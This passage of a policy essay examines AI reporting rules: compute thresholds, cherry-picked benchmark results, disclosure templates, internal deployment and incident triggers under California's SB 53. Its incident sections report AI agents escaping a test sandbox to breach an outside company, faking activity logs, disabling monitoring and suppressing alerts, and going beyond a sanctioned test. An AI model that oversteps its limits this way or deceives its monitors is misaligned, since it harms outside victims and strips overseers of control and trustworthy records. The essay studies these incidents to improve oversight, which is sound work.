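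Share of assets is a poor guide for AI, because one small developer could account for much of the risk. Suppose nine large developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and one small developer with weak safeguards and 2% of all training compute has a 2% chance. A rule that excluded the small developer would cover 98% of training compute but miss about 69% of the expected number of catastrophes (0.02 out of 0.029 per year).

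These figures are invented, and the truth may be less extreme. Large developers usually reach new capabilities first, and by the time a small one catches up, others may have prepared defenses. But given Kaplan's figures, compute is a weaker guide to which developers have reached those capabilities, and no measure of size shows how good a developer's safeguards are. Excluding small filers would also save less work than it does for Form PF, where dropping half the filers relieves a large number of firms. If a dozen AI developers had to report, dropping half of them would leave a regulator with only six fewer sets of reports to read.

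### How to make avoidance harder

A rule can reduce the benefit of staying just below a reporting threshold by requiring anyone who crosses it to keep reporting for a set period. Under Form 13F, a manager whose holdings exceed $100 million at the end of any month in a calendar year must file for the last quarter of that year and the first three quarters of the next. A manager with $101 million on 31 January 2026 would therefore have to file four reports, even if it sold shares and held only $60 million by the end of the year.

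An AI law should not copy this rule's long delay before the first report. Larch would not have to file until 14 February 2027, more than a year after it crossed the threshold. A developer could train and release several models in that time.

The audit rule for listed companies sets a lower threshold for leaving coverage than for entering it. A company whose float had crossed $75 million remained covered until its float fell below $50 million, a figure the SEC raised to $60 million in 2020. SB 53 has no such buffer around its $500 million revenue threshold. A developer with revenue of $510 million in one year and $490 million in the next would lose its status as a large developer, even if its models had become more dangerous.

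In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting for companies that were training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. A company that stopped would have had to keep responding to the department for seven more quarters, if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. The department never adopted the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. For a developer that alternates between large training runs and periods of distillation, almost two years of continued reporting would cover much of what it did with the large model.

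To deal with split runs, a rule should add together the compute of affiliates and of companies that train under a shared plan. It should also count earlier training by someone else, with a limit so that a student who makes minor changes to a public model doesn't become a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a workable limit. A company that modifies another's model generally becomes its provider if it adds more than a third of the original compute. In the example above, the second company added 4 × 10²⁵ to the original 7 × 10²⁵, or 57%, so it would have to report. Distilled models need a separate clause because they use so little compute of their own. It could require developers to report on any model distilled from a covered one unless the regulator's tests show that the dangerous abilities are gone.

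Early notice helps a regulator check the count before a dispute arises. The EU's two-week notice period can start before a provider reaches the threshold, as soon as it learns that it will. SB 53 also covers a developer that has begun a large enough training run, but doesn't require it to notify the state then. A rule could require notice at half the threshold, with a worksheet that shows what the developer has counted and left out. Then, while its model was still training, Hazel would have to defend how it treated discarded attempts.

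Every fixed threshold needs review. As chips become cheaper, more ordinary models cross a compute threshold, while better methods let dangerous models stay below it. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere and, under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, align with any definition adopted in federal law. Alignment makes reporting simpler for developers, but it would also bring any gap in the federal definition into California's rules.

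The department can only advise, and the legislature must pass a new law to change the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. *SB 1047*, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. Opponents of such powers reasonably worry that officials will keep expanding their own reach. Lawmakers could address that concern by letting the agency change the threshold only within limits set in the statute, such as between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and only after publishing its evidence.

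## Which facts about a model should a report contain?

A developer that must report on a model can still choose which test results readers see. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but not a list of every test they ran. The best-documented case of AI companies choosing among results comes from a public ranking of chatbots, where no reporting law applied.

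### Picking the best of many results

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The study also sampled contests in early 2025 to find unreleased models that companies were testing under false names.

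Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a leaderboard for image tasks. The site published a score only for the model a company released, so readers did not know how many others the company had tried.

The number of attempts matters because every score contains some luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and their scores differ only because of normally distributed measurement noise. A single score has about a 97.4% chance of landing less than 1.95 standard deviations above the variant's true level. The chance that all 27 do is 0.974²⁷, or about half. On average, the best of the 27 scores is about two standard deviations too high.

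Singh and colleagues tested this on the site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. A model with a 22-point lead beats its rival in only about 53% of votes, but that is enough to gain several places in a crowded ranking.

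LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as users vote on the released model. It adds that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any company. It also objects that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is only noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from that noise.

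The paper's largest estimates, which come from a simulation, are its weakest. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique that supports the operators' reply, points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ. It also distinguishes choosing a better model from choosing one that scored well by luck. A company that tries 27 different models and releases the best one may have given its users a better product. But the programmer Simon Willison argued that hiding the losing scores deprives the public of useful evidence about how well a company builds models.

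Neither side was neutral. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. But the operators conceded part of the point. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the resulting score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

The operators' main defense does not apply to safety reports. Users keep voting on a chatbot after its release, which gradually removes the effect of luck, but nobody automatically repeats a developer's safety test after publication. In the earlier example, where a dangerous model passes a test 30% of the time and a safe one 90%, a single passing result lowered the regulator's estimate of danger from 10% to just under 4%. If the developer instead runs the test five times, with independent results, and publishes only one passing result, the regulator's estimate should fall only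 to about 8.5%, because a dangerous model would pass at least once 83% of the time. If the developer published all five results and only two were passes, the regulator should raise its estimate to about 81%.

### What developers publish now

Developers publish many test results but often leave out what readers need to interpret them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its training compute and explains its risk tests. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not.

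The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models are safer.

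Companies often gave too little detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall probably exaggerates the decline in openness, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several others. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

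These scores predate SB 53, and nobody appears to have published a systematic study of developers' transparency reports under the law. It may not have changed the form of these reports much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says developers can comply through the system cards or model cards that many already publish with a new model, as long as the cards include the required information. Each company can therefore keep its own format and choose which tests to describe.

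Safety frameworks, which determine what many of these reports cover, have become more complete but remain uneven. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### What a template should require

A fixed template would require every developer to answer the same questions in the same units. The 2024 edition of the transparency index offers some evidence that this works. Fourteen companies filled in a standard report, and those in the index disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Several revealed their training compute for the first time. The template may not account for all of this disclosure, because the researchers also spent months discussing the answers with company staff. A regulator that sends out a form without following up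 should expect companies to disclose less.

The table shows what part of a completed template might look like for Hazel, the invented developer from the discussion of thresholds.

| Test | Safeguards | Attempts per task | New model | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 100 tasks | On | 1 | 4 solved | 3 solved |
| Hacking, 100 tasks | Off | 1 | 22 solved | 15 solved |
| Hacking, 100 tasks | Off | 10 | 61 solved | 34 solved |
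| Guiding beginners through laboratory work, 50 tasks | Off | 10 | No result: Hazel stopped the test after a software fault | 12 solved |

If Hazel could choose what to report, it could truthfully write that its new model solved 4 of 100 hacking tasks and leave out everything else.

**All tests run.** The report should list every test, including those that the model failed and those that the developer abandoned. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score. For safety reports, the rule could be limited to tests for a named hazard on the released model or a close variant of it, because developers run huge numbers of small automated checks during training and a list of them all would be useless. The developer could also group repeated runs if it gives their number and the range of results. Hazel could still relabel a bad result as a practice run,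 so it should have to log each test before starting it.

**Test conditions.** A test with the safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what an ordinary user can get from it. Readers need both because someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Arnold and Llerena list other facts outsiders needed to judge the incident, including the prompts and incentives the models received and how the models differed from public versions.

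A model's score also depends on how much effort the test allows. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. An attacker who can recognize a working answer will keep trying, so a score based on one attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. The report should give the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools and the exact version of the model. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the same version that customers could use.

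**A report should give a reason for every blank field.** An empty field can mean that the developer did not run a test, is hiding the result or had nothing to disclose. In the 2024 index, several companies explained that they had disclosed nothing about the workers who created their training data because they did not use any. A template can separate these cases by making the developer choose "not tested", "tested but withheld" or "does not apply" and briefly explain why. A developer with a bad result would then have to make a false statement to appear not to have tested its model. The state laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but leaving a field blank might be lawful.

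A report should include a **baseline**, which is the previous model's result under the same conditions. Hazel's result of 61 tasks means more beside the previous model's 34. Without the comparison, the developer could switch to a harder test and report a lower score for a more capable model. When a developer replaces a test that has become too easy, it should run the old and new tests side by side once. The transparency index had no such overlap, so readers can't tell how much of its fall from 58 to 41 came from the new indicators.

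Safety frameworks need a baseline too, because a developer can make a worrying result acceptable by raising its own threshold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared the changes between versions with the developers' own descriptions of them. Those descriptions did not properly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment was enough. About three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to identify these than changes that strengthened one.

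The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and nobody else independently checked them by hand. Whatever the true figures, publishing a marked-up copy of each revised framework would take little work and show every edit. SB 53 already requires a developer to publish a modified framework and justify any material change within 30 days, but the justification does not have to list each changed commitment. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy for each recent revision of its main framework, and Zhu found that the one he traced in full showed all five material changes.

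### Models that developers use internally

A report that covers only released models misses some of the most capable ones. It also misses risks that arise before release, such as an AI agent that inserts a flaw into the code used to train its successor. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies which facts developers should report.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts to disclose, in four categories. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the developer's core systems. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. The first definition is broader and better for a reporting rule. Under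 the second, Hazel could release a model to the public with safeguards, run the same model without them on its own training code, and report nothing about the internal use.

The table gives one item from each category and the main risk of disclosing it.

| Category | Example item | Disclosure risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking | Rivals may learn the developer's research strategy and speed up their own work |
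| Usage | Whether models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days | Rivals may learn how the developer organizes its research, and the public may object to how little humans supervise |
| Safety mitigations | Whether the developer has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors | Attackers, or a model that resists control, may learn how to evade the safeguards |
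| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, such as letting a model change its own weights | Weak internal rules may embarrass the company, which may then avoid examining them closely |

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks by giving the public a summary and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They accept that a regulator may still find the company's practices inadequate. That would hurt the developer, but revealing inadequate practices is one of the purposes of the report.

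Some developers already disclose facts of this kind. Anthropic reported that it spent 24 hours testing its Mythos Preview model for signs of misalignment before wide internal use, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Disclosure is therefore feasible, though these companies chose which facts to publish.

To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items:

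- the worrying behaviors that the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- the differences in capability between internal and public models;
- the safety measures in place;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

A company can easily answer the first and third items in general terms whether or not its safeguards work. David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A statement that the company monitored its agents would have been true before and after he found them. A regulator would learn more from the results of such tests, so they belong in the mandatory part of the report even though they are not among the paper's four priorities.

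The fourth item is harder to answer vaguely, but it needs more than a percentage. Suppose Hazel's models propose 10,000 changes a week to its training code, and five engineers review 90% of them. Each engineer then reviews 1,800 changes in a 40-hour week, with about 80 seconds for each. A report that gave only the 90% figure would make this look like close supervision. The report should also give the number of changes, the number of reviewers and how often they reject a change.

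Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report over a section in each system card, because developers also use models for work unconnected to any release.

### What must a developer send if it assesses little?

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the text reproduced on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page also calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the statute doesn't set a standard for these assessments or specify how detailed a summary must be.

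Read literally, the duty applies only to assessments that exist, so a developer that made none during a quarter would have nothing to summarize. The law partly closes this gap by requiring a large developer to follow its own safety framework, which has to cover internal use. If Hazel promised quarterly assessments in its framework, skipping one would break the law. But Hazel writes the framework, so it could promise an assessment only when a model's abilities "increase substantially" and decide for itself when that has happened. It could also make each assessment very brief.

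The wording penalizes thorough developers. Suppose a developer called Hazel runs twelve assessments in a quarter, and two produce worrying results. Its rival Rowan runs one, on its weakest frontier model, and finds nothing worrying. Hazel has to report two worrying results to the state and Rowan none, although Rowan's models may be more dangerous.

A rule with minimum assessments would make the comparison fairer, because Rowan could no longer look safer by testing less. Each quarter, both companies would have to run the same tests on the most capable model they use for privileged tasks, once with its everyday safeguards on and once with them off. The tests could cover hacking, sabotage of research code and evasion of monitoring. Each company would also have to report which systems the model can access and how much of its work humans review.

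The rule should keep the duty to summarize any other assessment, or developers might treat the minimum as a maximum. Developers would still have some incentive to avoid extra tests, since they would have to report them, but none could fall below the minimum. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports so that companies that look for problems don't suffer for finding them. With only about a dozen developers, though, a regulator could often guess which one had sent a report.

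Minimum assessments would cost developers more than SB 53's current duty does, especially if they had to repeat long tests on models that had barely changed. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to make a report's depth depend on how much capability or risk had increased since the last one. If little had changed in a quarter, Hazel could then reaffirm its previous findings, but it should first have to run a short test to confirm this.

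Even without requiring minimum assessments, California could require a developer that made no assessment to send a signed statement saying so and explaining why. Currently, officials who receive nothing may not know whether the developer found no reason to assess its models, chose a different schedule and told them late, or forgot.

### Would a template encourage box-ticking?

A developer can fill in every field of a template and still tell readers very little. California's AB 2013, a separate law that requires companies to describe the data they use to train generative AI, has already produced uninformative statements. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Google disclosed that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which is true of almost any large collection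 of text from the internet.

Templates can also become outdated quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores on two tests of software and research skills, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too highly for the results to be useful. A permanent test also gives developers time to train for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related fixed test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test is not the live leaderboard, which is a fair objection to the paper's claims about the ranking but doesn't weaken the evidence that companies can train for a fixed test.

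These problems are a reason to keep the mandatory part short and specific, but not to let each developer design its own report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that transparency requirements follow clear standards set by policymakers. A vague request for a description of training data lets a developer answer as Google did. Developers would find it much harder to answer vaguely if they had to state how many tests they ran, how many the model failed and whether the safeguards were on.

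The mandatory core could list the hazards and the facts to report, and leave the choice of tests to a regulator that can change them each year. Arnold and Llerena also favor limited rulemaking powers, because the most useful questions will change as regulators learn more. The regulator could keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train for them.

A free-text section would follow the core. Developers could use it to explain an unusual result, challenge a test they think is misleading, or describe a danger the form doesn't cover. It should include a few open questions, such as which result most surprised the developer's staff and which risk the developer feels least able to measure. Some developers will answer with reassurance, but they will still have to report failed tests in the core. If several developers raise the same new danger, the regulator can add a question about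 it to the next year's form.

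## Which incidents should have to be reported?

Developers can plan for a regular report, but an incident report is due when something goes wrong. Its value depends mostly on which events trigger it. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that even this was not a critical safety incident.

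### What the state laws count as an incident

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the four categories in the definition, three of which require actual harm.

Stealing or tampering with a model's weights has to be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same is true of losing control of a model. A developer that learns a thief has copied its best model therefore doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt. By then the weights may have changed hands several times, and it may be impossible to connect the injury to the theft.

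The law's catastrophe category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena take this to mean harm on the scale in the definition of catastrophic risk. On that reading, a model that did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone would fall outside the category, because the threshold for damage is $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the government and the public will usually know about such harm already, so reports limited to it would add little.

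**Deception** is the only category that can apply before anyone is harmed. An incident qualifies only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, having reached the internet during an internal evaluation. The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each of that category's conditions.

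They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, because the models bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the models might just have been using every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that strengthened the case for deception. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

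The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because the law's wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that the company had planned for an attack on a real business. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

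They considered the condition about catastrophic risk the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. However, the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach resembled both in kind, though not in scale. The law also doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as "material". If an incident shows that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the risk has doubled but is still small.

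Arnold and Llerena concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The finding about faked logs was not yet public. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

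Other incidents fell outside the law's scope. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. KQED had warned in July that silence from Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose, which proved correct in Meta's case.

### A trigger that depends on missing facts

The deception category requires a conclusion about risk before the investigation that would support it. To judge whether the breach showed increased catastrophic risk, an official would need to know how secure the test environment was, how hard the models were to stop and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena list these among the questions a good incident report would answer. Under the current laws, officials may never ask these questions, because the developer must first decide that the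 incident qualifies.

If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify for reporting, it doesn't have to tell anyone. Even Form 13F was stricter, since a manager had to ask the SEC for secrecy and the agency could refuse.

Requiring several uncertain conditions at once also makes reports rare. Suppose lawyers for Hazel, the invented developer, estimate a 60% chance that an incident meets each of the three conditions. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the incident meets all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. Hazel could decide in good faith not to report it, even though each condition is more likely than not to be met.

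Another weakness of triggers that require harm is that officials can learn little about a developer's safety from a year without reports. Suppose a careless developer loses control of its models 20 times a year and a careful one twice, and each loss of control has a 1% chance of injuring someone. The careless developer has an 82% chance of having no injuries to report that year (0.99²⁰), and the careful one has a 98% chance. An official who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a developer was careless should still put the chance at about 45% after a year without reports. If the law required developers to report every loss of control, the official would receive 20 reports from the careless developer and two from the careful one.

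When an incident qualifies, the report can be very short. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

### Three broader triggers

A law could list events that developers must report even if nobody is harmed. It could also cover near misses, in which a safeguard or luck prevented the event. Or it could require a brief notice of anything that reveals a serious danger, and let officials ask for more information. The table applies each approach to five invented incidents.

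| Incident | State laws now | Listed events | Listed events and near misses | Brief notice of any serious danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test breaks into an outside company, with no injuries | Arguably no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no known harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents switch off the developer's monitoring | Only if all three deception conditions are met | Yes | Yes | Yes |
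| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a safeguard stops it | Probably no | No | Yes | Probably yes |
| A planned test reveals unexpected skill at designing pathogens | No | No | No | Yes |

**Listed events.** Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even without harm. They would not make either one a precondition for reporting other incidents, because terms such as "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to define. A list can avoid much of this difficulty by naming events that an engineer can look up without having to predict a catastrophe. Examples include a model entering a system without the owner's permission, someone copying the weights without authorization, and a model disabling or suppressing monitoring.

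The list needs an exception for tests, since developers deliberately ask models to do dangerous things. According to KQED, one researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed environment and send a message. It did so, then went further than the challenge required. A sensible exception would cover only what the developer had authorized in writing before the test, so Anthropic would have to report the additional steps but not the escape. OpenAI would also have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had authorized an attack on an outside company.

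California has considered a list before, in the vetoed SB 1047, which covered events such as the theft of model weights and the failure of important controls. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but the bill also required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so a developer could have raised much the same doubts as under SB 53.

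**Near misses.** US aviation has long collected reports of events that could have ended badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a confidential system that the space agency NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator. People are encouraged to report by limited immunity from enforcement, which excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. Because NASA collects the reports, a pilot can admit a mistake without sending the admission directly to the agency that could punish the pilot.

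A duty to report near misses might have alerted the state before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, about two months before the breach became public. Reuters later linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that same month. Earlier reporting would still have depended on OpenAI recognizing what it was seeing.

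However, the aviation model does not fully suit AI companies. Pilots can die in the accidents that their reports help prevent, so they share the regulator's interest in safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better when risks are shared in this way, and that underreporting is common even when reports are mandatory. AI developers also want to avoid catastrophes, but a report may delay a valuable product. Companies should therefore be required to report near misses. Individual engineers, the closest equivalent to pilots, could also have a confidential way to report to a body that does not impose fines.

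Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Because this duty would be broad, the first notice could be simple, with a fuller report once the developer has resolved the incident or when officials request one.

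This is the only approach in the table that would catch the unexpected pathogen result, but it is the easiest to game. A developer can say that it expected the result or that the failure was minor. Requiring a notice for every event on the list would limit that discretion, and the broader duty could then cover dangers nobody had thought to list. An agency with the power to add events could list a new danger after the first few notices about it.

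Officials would also need authority to demand details, because developers that cooperate voluntarily can still limit what investigators examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access only to activity from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, although the company had seen irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or how well it had responded.

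No trigger works if the developer doesn't notice the incident. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. As with risk assessments, a reporting duty without a minimum standard for detecting incidents would reward a developer for not looking. Reports from victims can fill part of this gap. SB 53 already requires the state to accept incident reports from the public, so a company in Hugging Face's position could file one, but the same narrow definition of an incident applies.

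### Would the state receive too many reports?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended starting with a narrow set of harms, because reporting systems with broad criteria have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones. It also warned about the cost of reading reports. The US government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting system could cost billions of dollars to run over ten years, although the benefits are likely to be much larger.

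That system covers critical infrastructure across the whole economy, whereas only about a dozen companies train frontier models. California says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of a dozen developers reported 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive 960 notices. Reading them at half an hour each would take one person about 12 weeks. If one in ten also needed a week's investigation, the work would occupy two or three full-time staff. They would need to be skilled and well paid, but the cost would be small compared with the risks they were monitoring.

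Requiring developers to report every blocked action as a near miss could still produce too many notices. An agent may try a forbidden command thousands of times a day without danger. The rule could let developers report the total number of these attempts at regular intervals, and require individual notices only when an attempt got past a safeguard or was stopped by the last one.

The 2025 report proposed the narrow criteria as a starting point. It recommended that agencies review submissions frequently, and suggested that lawmakers consider letting agencies expand the criteria. California started with narrow criteria but left changes to the definition to the legislature. Moreover, if no reports arrive, agencies cannot learn which incidents the criteria miss by reviewing submissions.

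A short notice takes developers little effort, and they have to write one only after an incident. Detailed reports take more work, so the same report recommends matching the amount of documentation to the severity of the event. Monitoring requires the most resources, and it became an issue when OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

### OpenAI's call to amend SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information.

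The word "could" makes this proposal broader than the current law in one respect, because it requires neither injury nor a successful attack. But the definition covers only threats to outsiders. The theft of OpenAI's own weights would not qualify, and neither would agents disabling its internal monitoring, unless another company's data was also at risk. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal security controls, but a duty to protect systems or monitor models would not by itself require a developer to tell the state what it found.

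Some observers suspected that the request served OpenAI's interests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company specializing in AI control systems, as arguing that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. A year earlier, while lobbying for fewer state requirements, OpenAI had itself warned that early-stage companies often cannot absorb such costs. According to The Next Web, the journalist Pranav Dixit suspected that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

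Kimura added that the rules might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. The suspicion that they do is a better argument against expensive monitoring requirements for small companies than against incident reports, because writing a notice costs little for a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. A more useful objection is that OpenAI's definition closely fits the kind of incident the company had already disclosed and leaves out others it might find harder to explain.

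California's legislative session ended ten days after the request. Lawmakers passed two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists them among the most discussed bills of the session. The definition of a critical safety incident appears to have stayed the same. On 18 September, the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The order also directed a state agency to speed up the new oversight laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances `Kill Switch'* (2026). The safety standards the Governor announced in November are still recommendations.

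### The lawsuit and the risk of punishing candor

In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not on a failure to report under SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the breach. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices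 and give up any profits from them.

The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI allegedly responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The company replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. A court may reject the state's allegations. But if developers had been required to report each loss of control, the state would have received OpenAI's reports as the incidents happened, instead of having to subpoena the company afterwards.

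The lawsuit also gives developers a reason to be cautious about disclosure. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that publishing less is safer. Silence has legal risks too, since the complaint criticizes OpenAI for withholding information as well as for unsafe testing, and a victim may trace an attack to its source. But many internal incidents have no outside victim, so a developer that says nothing about them may never be found out.

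Limited immunity could reduce this problem without excusing dangerous conduct. If a developer reported an incident promptly and completely, the state could agree not to seek a penalty for it. The immunity would not cover false statements, deliberate violations or failure to fix a known weakness, and victims could still sue for their losses. Suppose Hazel reports in March that one of its agents entered an outside server, and the state imposes no penalty. If Hazel leaves the weakness in place and another agent exploits it in June, the state could use the March report to prove that Hazel knew about it.

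## When should reports be due?

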